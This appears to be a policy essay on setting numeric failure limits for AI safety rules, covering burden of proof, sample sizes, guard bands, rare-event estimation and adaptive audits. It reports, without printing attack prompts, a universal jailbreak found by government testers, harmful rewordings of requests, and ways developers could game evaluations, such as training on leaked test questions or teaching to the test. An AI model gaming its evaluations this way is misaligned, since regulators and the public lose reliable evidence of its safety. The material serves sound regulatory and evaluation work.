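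The acceptable risk is much lower here, though, because re-identification usually harms one person at a time, while one person who recovers a weapons capability could harm thousands. European and Canadian drug regulators accept a 9% chance of identifying a trial participant, but a 9% chance of recovering a weapons capability would be far too high. A hospital can also delete a column of birth dates and check that it is gone, but a developer can't do that with a model's knowledge of a pathogen.

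Content exclusion resembles exhaust regulation. In both cases, testers can measure how often or how much a widely used product emits something harmful without understanding how the product works inside, though the test may miss what happens in ordinary use. But an abusive image is no less harmful because other users get good answers, whereas clean cars help offset a dirty one's fumes. Users' intentions also differ. Some drivers remove their exhaust filters, but few people buy a car to make it pollute, while many users of image generators are trying to get forbidden images. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard users try as well as on the system. A provider can also replace its model overnight, while a car changes little after it leaves the factory.

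### Deciding before or after the event

The classic analysis of this choice, Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes laws by when they get their content. Kaplow calls a speed limit a rule because its content is set before anyone drives. He calls a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard because it gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver was going too fast. These terms are confusing here because a technical standard with pass marks, like China's, consists largely of what Kaplow calls rules. "Open test" is a clearer name for what he calls a standard.

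Rules cost more to write than open tests, because someone has to gather the evidence and settle the number in advance, but they cost less to use. Under an open test, every company has to guess what the law requires and every court has to work it out again. Suppose an agency spends $5 million to set a limit on the failure rate, while a company or court spends $100,000 each time it works out what "adequate" means for one system. Setting the number in advance is cheaper once there are more than 50 cases. Rules also tend to guide behaviour better, since people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to do it.

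By this reasoning, fixed numbers suit content exclusion and erasure better than they suit capability removal. Thousands of services can generate images, and one developer may receive thousands of erasure requests. Only a few companies build models powerful enough to cause serious worries about weapons, and each new model may raise questions that nobody anticipated. But a court ruling after the event comes too late if the weights are already public, so an open test makes sense for those models only if experts apply it before release.

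A numeric limit can catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, and it is hard to correct once it is in a statute. The EU's NOx limit for new diesel cars has stayed at 80 mg/km since 2014. That stability protects the public from quiet weakening, but a statutory limit on the cost of recovering a capability could become useless within a year as attacks improve. An agency can more easily raise or lower a limit in a technical standard. The dispute over the EU's conformity factor showed how a technical adjustment can loosen a limit legislators chose, so the statute should cap how far the agency can move the number.

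### Regulating results or conduct

Under performance-based regulation, the law sets a result and the company chooses how to achieve it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that this freedom often makes such rules more effective and efficient than those that prescribe a design. The argument is strong for AI because methods change quickly. If a law had required developers in 2024 to use RMU, then a leading unlearning method, it would have locked in a technique that training on five examples could largely undo.

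The danger of a numeric limit is that a company has to pass only the test. In a post on the blog Notice & Comment, regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash call an earlier American case "eerily similar" to Volkswagen's. In the 1990s, heavy truck engines had to meet a limit in a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, the most the agency had ever collected in such a settlement.

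A company can also defeat the purpose of a test without hiding anything. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls this "teaching to the test". A developer would be doing the same if it trained its model to refuse the kinds of request in a known question bank and did nothing about other kinds.

Performance rules also work badly when the result takes years to appear. New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s, and many houses built under it later leaked. In 2009, PwC estimated for the government that there were about 42,000 of them. An inspector couldn't see that a new wall would rot. Similarly, testers examining a new open model can't try the attacks that people will invent later.

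The alternative is to regulate what the company does. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and David Lazer argue that a duty to plan and follow internal procedures suits problems where the government can't easily measure results and companies differ too much for one prescribed method. There is some evidence that such duties work. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in US states that required pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, though the effect faded after about six years.

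Aviation combines a numeric limit with a required procedure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure per billion hours for functions such as flight control. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation by one system. Aviation authorities therefore also rely on a software standard, DO-178, which requires manufacturers to document every stage of development. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way. But manufacturers can follow the procedure and still build software to an unsafe specification. The flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX largely did what its specification required, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

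Levy and Perl want AI regulators to set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and testers to calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. This separates the political question of how much failure to accept from the technical question of how often the system fails. Their testing tool measures the effect of random disturbances but excludes deliberate attacks. It might suit an automatic braking system, on which they demonstrate it, but it can't test compliance with a duty that users are trying to defeat.

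For content exclusion, a rule-writer should set the limit in a technical standard that can be updated, cap that limit in the statute, and let providers choose their safeguards. Erasure needs a required procedure with records, because nobody can prove from a finished model that its developer erased anything. Where a mathematical certificate is possible, a technical standard can also set the largest permitted $\varepsilon$. For capability removal, experts should decide before release, but within numerical limits that they can tighten but not relax. Otherwise the test could become as open to interpretation as HIPAA's requirement that the risk of re-identification be "very small".

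### What existing AI rules chose

Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites that carry pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. The regulator, Ofcom, says in its guidance that checks should be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It lists methods that could qualify, such as matching a face to an identity document, and some that can't, such as asking users to tick a box. Ofcom hasn't set a numerical pass mark, though it has left open the possibility. It can still enforce the standard in flagrant cases. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million for lacking adequate checks.

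The test is less useful to a site that is trying to comply. Suppose software estimates age from a face, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If the site admits everyone who appears to be at least 18, about 21% of 16-year-olds get in. If it admits only people who appear to be at least 25, about 0.02% of 16-year-olds get in, but about 88% of 22-year-olds have to prove their age some other way. Ofcom's guidance leaves the site to choose one of these thresholds or one in between.

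New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios for software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion, but it sets no minimum ratio. Each year an independent auditor must calculate the ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

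The city doesn't require a margin of error. With 50 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.44 to 1.29, so the software might actually favour women. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its software has too little influence on hiring to be covered.

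California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on procedure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it tests against them, and then follow the framework. New York and Illinois have also built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, companies define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Letting developers write their own commitments can reward vagueness, because it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "robust safeguards" than a promise to keep its failure rate below 1%. The EU code limits this problem by requiring measurable risk tiers, though the company still chooses them.

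None of the three main proposals before the US Congress in late 2026 appears to set an error rate. The numbers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) determine which companies it covers and what counts as a catastrophe. In the text introduced in July, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. The largest developers must hire a licensed assessor to judge this, and applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and metrics for the government to approve.

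This is HIPAA's expert determination with a licence added, which the government can revoke if models that the assessor verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But developers still choose which assessor to hire, and an assessor with more lenient metrics may attract more clients. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would address payments and ownership more easily than the pressure to be lenient. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, defends the approach in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, arguing that technology moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and freeze them. That is a good reason to keep numeric limits out of the statute, but it doesn't rule out limits that an agency can update.

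*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would also rely on independent assessors. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. A numerical limit would therefore fit most clearly in that bill, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which is another procedural duty.

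### The objection that a limit licenses harm

A woman whose photograph has been turned into a sexual image may find it offensive that the law permits one such failure in every 100,000 requests. The limit seems to allow a certain number of victims, and to let the company stop improving once it complies.

But a law that doesn't state an acceptable rate of violations still allows one. If a regulator investigates only services that produce large numbers of abusive images, companies learn that producing a few is safe. An expert who certifies that a risk is "very small" has accepted some level of risk, even if nobody wrote it down. Even under a total ban, the rate tolerated in practice depends on how many violations the authorities find and decide to pursue.

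The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains such a hidden rate. If a model's expected benefits are $B$ and a catastrophe would cost $H$, one natural reading is that the benefits outweigh the risk whenever the probability $p$ of a catastrophe satisfies

$$p < \frac{B}{H}.$$

If the benefits were $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the law would tolerate a 20% chance of catastrophe, a limit no legislator would vote for if the bill stated it. An assessor who put the benefits at $1 billion would tolerate a 1% chance.

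This reply doesn't prove that stating the rate is always better. A published number can become a target, and it may make a failure seem more respectable. But whether companies let their failure rates rise to the limit depends partly on who bears the statistical uncertainty. A generic drug exactly at the edge of the permitted range will almost always fail the test, so its maker has to aim well inside the range. A published limit also gives victims something specific to challenge, since it is easier to argue that one in 100,000 is too high than to dispute a word like "adequate".

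US food law shows how to set a numeric limit without treating everything below it as acceptable. FDA can act against peanut butter that averages 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams. Manufacturers below that level must still avoid insanitary conditions and keep defects as low as is currently feasible. They also can't blend a bad batch with a clean one to lower the average. Under a similar rule for AI, a provider within its limit would still break the law if it neglected a feasible improvement, and it couldn't offset sexual images with good answers on unrelated topics.

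## Setting the limit, the burden of proof and the sample size

No one can apply a numeric limit until the rule also states who must prove what, how often the test may give a wrong verdict, and how many trials it needs. The rule-writer should decide these in that order, because the sample size depends on the limit and the other two decisions. The rule-writer should also finish before anyone tests a system, because a developer who has seen the results can often get the verdict they want by choosing the burden of proof or the sample size.

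### From tolerated harm to a limit

If a legislature will tolerate at most $N$ failures a year from a service that receives $V$ relevant requests a year, the limit is

$$L = \frac{N}{V}.$$

Suppose a regulator decides that an image generator should not operate if its safeguards let through more than 500 sexualised images of real people a year. The maximum failure rate would then be 0.01% for a service that receives 5 million requests for such images a year, and 1% for one that receives 50,000.

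A single rate for everyone would let the largest services create the most victims, though it would be simpler. A limit that tightens with volume would be strictest for the companies that can best afford testing. It could also drive abusers to small services with weak safeguards, so the rule needs a maximum rate that applies to every service. Because volume changes after launch, the rule could set the limit by bands of volume and require a new test when a service moves up a band.

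No calculation can determine the limit $N$, so the legislature has to choose it and defend that choice in public. The limit should be far lower for images of children than for copied song lyrics.

### Opposite verdicts from the same data

Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and an inspector gives a system 1,000 independent prompts and sees 8 failures. The observed rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%. Neither side can prove its case, so the system stays on the market if the regulator must prove a breach and stays off if the developer must prove compliance.

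| Failures in 1,000 trials | Regulator must prove a breach | Developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 to 15 | Pass | Fail |
| 16 or more | Fail | Fail |

Both columns use 95% confidence. A system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of failing under the middle column and at most a 5% chance of passing under the right-hand column.

The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a small test. A regulator that must prove a breach needs at least four failures in 100 prompts. A test of that size would catch a system that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, only about 14% of the time, compared with 85% for a test of 1,000 prompts. A developer that must prove compliance can't pass with 100 prompts even if its system has no failures, so it has a reason to pay for a larger test.

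The developer should have to prove compliance before release, at least where a mistake could do serious or permanent harm. The developer knows the system best and can keep working on a product that isn't ready. The regulator should have to prove a breach before it imposes a fine, because it is unfair to fine a company whose system may well comply.

A rule can apply both burdens to one limit. A new system with 8 failures in 1,000 would not get approval, but the same result from an approved system would not lead to a fine. The regulator could instead order a larger test. The statute has to provide for this, because the international standard on judging conformity, *Statistical methods*, has no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

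### Guard bands

Measurement laboratories handle the same problem with a guard band, a gap between the legal limit and the measured value at which someone acts. Under JCGM (2012), guidance from an international committee on measurement, a tester can use the band to protect the consumer, by accepting only items that measure comfortably inside the limit, or to protect the producer, by rejecting only items that measure clearly outside it.

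Speeding tickets use a guard band that protects the producer, in this case the driver. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, the radar's standard uncertainty is 2% and the police want 99.9% confidence that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above. Without a guard band, an item that measures exactly at the limit can have a 50% chance of getting the wrong verdict.

For a failure rate, the band that protects the public is approximately

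$$w = 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L(1-L)}{n}}.$$

With a limit of 1% and 1,000 trials, $w$ is about 0.52 percentage points, so the developer needs an observed rate below 0.48%, which allows at most the four failures shown in the table. With 10,000 trials, an observed rate of 0.83% is low enough. A developer with a mediocre system can therefore narrow the band by running more trials, but it can't change the limit.

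A band that protects the producer encourages careless testing, since a careless test widens the band. According to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by the global laboratory accreditation association ILAC, anti-doping rules avoid this by fixing the same band for every laboratory. Regulators can also cap the uncertainty. JCGM describes a rule for measuring instruments that uses no guard band but requires the uncertainty to be at most a third of the permitted error. Applying that rule to a 1% failure rate would take about 3,600 trials.

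ILAC also describes a scheme with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The conditional verdicts cover results within one guard band of the limit on either side. An AI regulator could use them to decide who has to retest and how soon. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before any measurement, because widening the guard band can turn a pass into a fail.

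If a test has a 5% chance of passing a system that breaks the limit, the share of approved systems that break it can be higher or lower than 5%, depending on how many of the tested systems comply. In an example from JCGM, a factory makes 100 resistors, of which 90 meet the specification. Inspection with a guard band accepts 83 good resistors and one bad one, and rejects seven good ones and nine bad ones. One in ten of the bad resistors is accepted, but only one in 84 of the accepted resistors is bad, because most of the 100 were good. Nearly half of the rejected resistors are good. If most AI developers comply, a large share of the systems that a strict test rejects may also be compliant.

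### How many trials

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials to prove compliance. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

This test is easy for the regulator to specify, but it rejects most systems whose true failure rate is only half the limit. Using a larger sample and allowing some failures gives such systems a much better chance of passing, with the same protection for the public.

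| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | About 1,700 | 76% | Over 99% |
| 20 | About 2,900 | 94% | Over 99% |

In every row, a system exactly at the 1% limit passes about 5% of the time. A developer could choose its row in advance, perhaps picking the smallest test if it thinks its system is very safe and a larger one if it thinks the system is closer to the limit.

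To plan a test, the rule-writer also has to choose a failure rate $g$, below the limit, at which a developer should usually pass. A standard approximation for the sample size is then

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_a\sqrt{L(1-L)} + z_b\sqrt{g(1-g)}}{L-g}\right)^2,$$

where $z_a$ is 1.64 for a 5% chance of a false pass and $z_b$ is 0.84 for a 20% chance of a false fail. With $L$ at 1% and $g$ at 0.5%, this gives about 2,000 trials. If a developer at 0.8% should also have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 14,000.

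About 1,900 trials would also be enough for a 10% chance of each error when $g$ is 0.5%. Since error rates of 5% and 20% need nearly the same number of trials as 10% and 10%, the choice between them depends on which error matters more. For an open-weight model that might help someone make a weapon, even a 5% chance of a false pass seems too high. For copied song lyrics, 10% might be reasonable, because the owner can still sue.

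### Whether safer models are harder to test

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit. The main bound in the paper concerns calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the questions where it reports 90% confidence, the gap there is ten percentage points. For $m$ questions with known answers and an error rate $\varepsilon$, Wang proves that in the worst case the uncertainty in the estimated calibration error can't shrink faster than

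$$\left(\frac{K\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

apart from constants and a possible logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the gap changes smoothly as confidence changes, and $K$ limits how steeply it can change. Halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many questions, whereas halving the uncertainty of a failure rate takes four times as many. On a well-known exam with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 0.028 for calibration error and 0.006 for accuracy.

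The bound matters for a rule that requires a medical system to report its confidence correctly, but it doesn't apply to a limit on the failure rate. With a fixed limit, a safer system is easier to clear, as the last two columns of the table above show. If lawmakers make the limit ten times stricter as technology improves, the test needs about ten times as many trials. Wang also finds that detecting a calibration error as large as the error rate itself takes at least roughly $1/\varepsilon$ questions, which resembles the rule of three.

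### Related prompts and repeated attempts

These sample sizes count independent trials. If a test has $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ similar ones, and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 1,000 prompts in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, that is $1000/4.8$, or about 208. If all 1,000 pass, the developer has shown a failure rate below about 1.4%, not 0.3%. The test would miss the 1% limit even though it used more than three times as many prompts as the limit seems to require.

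A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation $\rho$, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate $\rho$ from another model or an earlier version that did fail. Without such an estimate, the cautious approach is to count groups instead of prompts. In this example there are 50 groups, and 50 clean results show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%.

Repeating one prompt many times precisely measures the model's failure rate on that prompt but reveals little about others, even similar ones. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time with the worst rewording. A tester with a fixed number of tries should therefore usually use them on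 different subjects and wordings.

Repeated attempts at the whole test create another problem. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but if the developer can try ten times with new prompts, its chance of passing at least once is

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

A worse system gains less. At a true rate of 2%, ten attempts at the 299-trial test would succeed about 2.4% of the time.

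A rule can allow ten attempts if it divides the 5% among them. Each attempt would then have a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which requires 528 clean trials instead of 299. The regulator must also know about every attempt, including any the developer made privately with the official test. Dividing the error rate in the same way protects developers from repeated inspections. A regulator that inspects a system at the limit ten times, with a 5% chance of a false fail each time, has up to a 40% chance of finding a breach by luck. Testers can also check results continuously without increasing the error rate if they use a method designed for this from the start.

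### Making a bad system unprofitable to submit

A developer with a bad system may still take the test if it can gain enough from passing by luck. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, analyse a regulator that sees only a system's outputs and grants licences according to test results. If entering costs $C$ and a licence can earn at most $R$, a non-compliant developer expects no profit as long as its chance of a false pass is at most

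$$\frac{C}{R}.$$

With a fee of $1 million and possible revenue of $20 million, a 5% chance that a noncompliant system passes is low enough to keep developers from profiting, on average, by submitting one. If the possible revenue is $1 billion, that chance is worth $50 million, so the permitted chance falls to 0.1%. Testing against a 1% failure limit would then take 688 trials with no failures. Retrying doesn't make submitting a noncompliant system profitable either, if the developer pays the full fee for each attempt.

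Singh and colleagues then prove that a regulator can deter every non-compliant developer while keeping entry profitable for every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convex means that a random mixture of non-compliant systems must also be non-compliant, and closed means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary. A limit on one average failure rate can meet this condition, because a mixture of two systems that each fail at least 1% of the time also fails at least 1% of the time.

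A checklist usually doesn't meet it. Suppose a rule sets separate limits of 1% for obscene images and for privacy violations. One model has rates of 0.2% and 1.6%, and another has 1.6% and 0.2%, so both break the rule. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random has a rate of 0.9% for each harm and complies. In the paper's model, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two models' earnings, so a regulator that makes both models unprofitable also makes the compliant mixture unprofitable.

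The paper treats such mixing as a way to evade regulation without improving the models. That seems too harsh for content exclusion, since users would see fewer failures of the kind each model produces too often. One suggested remedy, regulating a weighted average, could be worse, because it would let a provider offset violations of one person's privacy by producing less obscenity.

Drug regulators already use a rule that fails the convexity condition, because a mixture of overly strong and overly weak tablets can have an acceptable average. The two one-sided tests for generics still work well because they aren't required to pass every product that is barely inside the range. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about borderline developers who face several limits at once. If a rule sets seven separate 1% limits and each is tested with 1,700 independent prompts, a developer at 0.5% on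 every limit has about a 15% chance of passing all seven tests. With 2,900 prompts per limit, the chance is about 63%. Separate limits for serious harms are still worth having, but they need larger samples.

The incentive argument assumes that developers know how good their systems are and care about expected profit. A start-up spending investors' money to win a market may accept a bad gamble, so the regulator still needs the power to stop a release.

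### When failures are too rare to sample

Showing that a system meets a limit of one violation in a million answers takes about three million trials without a violation. At an assumed cost of one cent per trial, that is $30,000, which a large developer can easily afford. For a limit of one in a billion, the cost is $30 million. Finding millions of unrelated prompts may be harder than paying for the answers. Grading errors are also a problem. If the limit is one in 10,000 and the grading software wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, even a system that never violates the rule will appear to do so at ten times the permitted rate.

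**Testing the risky requests separately** can reduce the sample size. Levy and Perl suggest dividing the limit among different conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose attempts to get forbidden images make up 0.1% of requests and cause almost all failures. An overall limit of one in a million then allows a 0.1% failure rate among those attempts, which a tester can check with 2,995 trials with no failures. This smaller sample is enough only if ordinary requests almost never fail, which the test doesn't check.

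**Importance sampling** makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to produce a less safe version, collect its answers and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the altered version once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is

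$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{500} = 0.0001.$$

In the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. It was checked against 10,000 direct samples per query, so its accuracy for much rarer failures is less certain. If the altered model seldom fails in the ways that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low.

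**Splitting** breaks a rare event into more common steps. Nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to a model's internal signals to estimate probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The tests covered only small models with up to four layers, and the event was the choice of one particular next token, which is much simpler than a harmful conversation. The method was often more accurate than an older one that tended to overestimate, but Parulekar and Liu point out that overestimates may be preferable in a cautious audit. Overestimates also suit a rule under which the developer must prove compliance. Regulators should not accept an estimate of exactly zero as proof, because some methods return zero when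 their search finds nothing.

Extrapolation from common failures to rare ones assumes that the pattern continues. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same population as the queries users will send. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low 34% of the time. A rule that accepted such forecasts would need a wide guard band, perhaps requiring the forecast to be no more than a hundredth of the limit.

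**Surrogate measures** replace the rare harm with something testers can observe more often. For example, a developer might show that its model produces forbidden images in under 1% of attempts and that its filter misses under 1% of those images. Together, these results imply a failure rate below one in 10,000. Two tests of 368 trials each, with no failures in either, would support that conclusion with 95% confidence, while a direct test would need 29,956 trials without a failure. But testers have to try the filter on the images the model produces when it fails, since those may be unusually hard to detect. Collecting 368 of them from a model that fails 1% of the time takes about 36,800 attempts, more than the direct test. Testers could collect images faster from a less safe model, but the filter may catch those images more easily.

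The certificates that Levy and Perl propose also rely on a surrogate. Their tool makes many small random changes to an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those values and calculates how often the model would choose that answer, even if it never did during the test. When researchers tried this on language models by adding typing errors, the values often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee didn't hold. Two estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate. An error of that size is small enough for a limit of 5%, but it is 1,700 times as large as a limit of one in a million.

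To cover many inputs, the tool averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. The margin is safe but very wide. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this method requires about 15,000 inputs even if the estimated failure rate is zero, compared with 299 in the exact calculation. Levy and Perl's braking example uses a limit of one in a billion, which would require about 2.3 billion billion images at 99% confidence under the same formula. The example is a proof of concept, and they haven't certified a real system.

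If nobody can run enough trials or check the assumptions behind a shortcut, approval shouldn't depend on a number that the test can't establish. The legislature can keep one in a billion as a design target but base approval on things an inspector can verify, such as whether the developer excluded the dangerous material from training, installed independent safeguards and can withdraw the system. It can also set a measurable limit on an earlier step, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past the first filter. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so a regulator that can't rule out a catastrophic failure may have to refuse the release.

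## Choosing the test cases, the tester and the access

A 1% limit on failures has no definite meaning until the rule names the requests it covers. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to an image service is for a forbidden image, the service wrongly fulfils 1% of those, and it never fails on anything else. Its failure rate is 0.001% across all ordinary traffic and 1% on forbidden requests. If an attacker then finds a wording that works four times in five, the same service has an 80% failure rate on requests that use that wording.

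### Three test populations

**Typical use** is the right population for estimating the total harm a service does. The inspector can use a random sample from the provider's logs, but the inspector, not the provider, should draw it from the requests as users sent them, before any filtering. In the example above, 10,000 random requests would include only about ten for forbidden images, far too few to measure how the service handles them.

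**High-risk use** covers only requests of the kind the rule is about, and suits most content-exclusion rules. The provider's record of blocked requests is probably the best source of test cases, but it omits attempts the provider failed to notice. The inspector should therefore add requests from accounts later found to have produced forbidden images.

**The worst case** is the highest failure rate a skilled attacker can cause. It matters most for capability removal, because one success may be enough to cause a disaster, and anyone can copy the attacker's method.

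### Budgeting a search

A random sample of prompts is poor evidence of how safeguards will hold up against attackers, because an attacker reads each refusal, adjusts the wording and tries again. If one wording in 100,000 defeats the safeguards, a test of 3,000 random wordings will miss it 97% of the time.

A rule can instead specify how much effort it must take testers to find a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. A rule could set a minimum for this time, for example by requiring that a skilled team need more than 100 hours, on average, to find such a technique.

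If testers make discoveries at a constant rate, 300 hours without one are enough to show with 95% confidence that a discovery takes at least 100 hours on average, by the rule of three. One discovery after six hours is much less informative, since the average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. Testers should therefore keep searching after the first success and report how many distinct methods they find per 100 hours. The constant rate is only an approximation, because testers learn as they go and also run out of ideas.

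The budget has to cover expertise and tools as well as time. A regulator can check a team's skill by giving it a system with known weaknesses, and can disregard the team's clean results if it misses those weaknesses. If the testers use AI agents to search, the rule should count attempts and computing costs too.

Two teams working separately can also help estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and another finds eight, four of which are the same. The second team found 40% of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

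### Audits that can stop at any time

A good tester chooses each test based on earlier results and stops when the evidence seems convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does.

The auditor keeps a running evidence score, which starts at 1. Let $L$ be the permitted failure rate and $r$ a higher rate that the auditor suspects. In the simplest version, after $f$ failures and $s$ acceptable answers the score is

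$$E = \left(\frac{r}{L}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{1-r}{1-L}\right)^{s}.$$

If $L$ is 15% and $r$ is 40%, each failure multiplies the score by about 2.67 and each acceptable answer multiplies it by about 0.71. Five failures in ten answers bring the score to about 24. The auditor can declare a breach as soon as the score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false fail, so the threshold is 20 for a 5% chance.

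The method works like a fair bet. If the true failure rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is $0.15 \times 2.67 + 0.85 \times 0.71 = 1$, so the auditor gains nothing on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however they choose their bets or when to stop. The same reasoning protects a developer whose system meets the limit for every group of cases the auditor may choose.

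To pass a system, the auditor uses a second score, which rises with acceptable answers. The auditor starts this score only after using up a search budget fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before then, because the auditor might still find a weakness.

The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that was weak in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Another auditor had to discover it, using small neural networks that predicted after each answer where the model would fail next. This auditor did much better than auditors who followed a fixed plan, who often passed the defective model.

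The second experiment used a real system that extracts details such as patients' housing from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold, so it would have passed a test based on the average. But its accuracy across 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

These small samples were enough because the failures were common. With a 1% limit and a suspected rate of 10%, two failures in 18 answers would prove a breach. But if the second score compares a 1% failure rate with 0.1%, a system needs at least 332 acceptable answers after the search budget runs out to pass. The experiments also looked only for weaknesses affecting at least 5% of cases, and a jailbreak may depend on much rarer wording. A pass means this auditor's search stopped finding failures, so Zhou and colleagues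 warn against calling a system robust after a weak audit.

### Leaked questions and special versions

A developer who writes the test questions, as providers probably do in China, can train the model to answer them. Suppose a model fails 2% of new questions but none of the 600 it has practised. If a test of 1,000 questions includes those 600, the model will fail about 0.8% of the test and appear to meet a 1% limit.

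Testers should write their own questions, keep them secret and include new ones each time. If a model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also read the questions as they arrive. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", and a rule could require this.

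The version that testers examine may also differ from the one users get. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the model's safeguards and said that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. Transformer reported that AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. Nothing suggests that OpenAI gave testers a special version to deceive them, but the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

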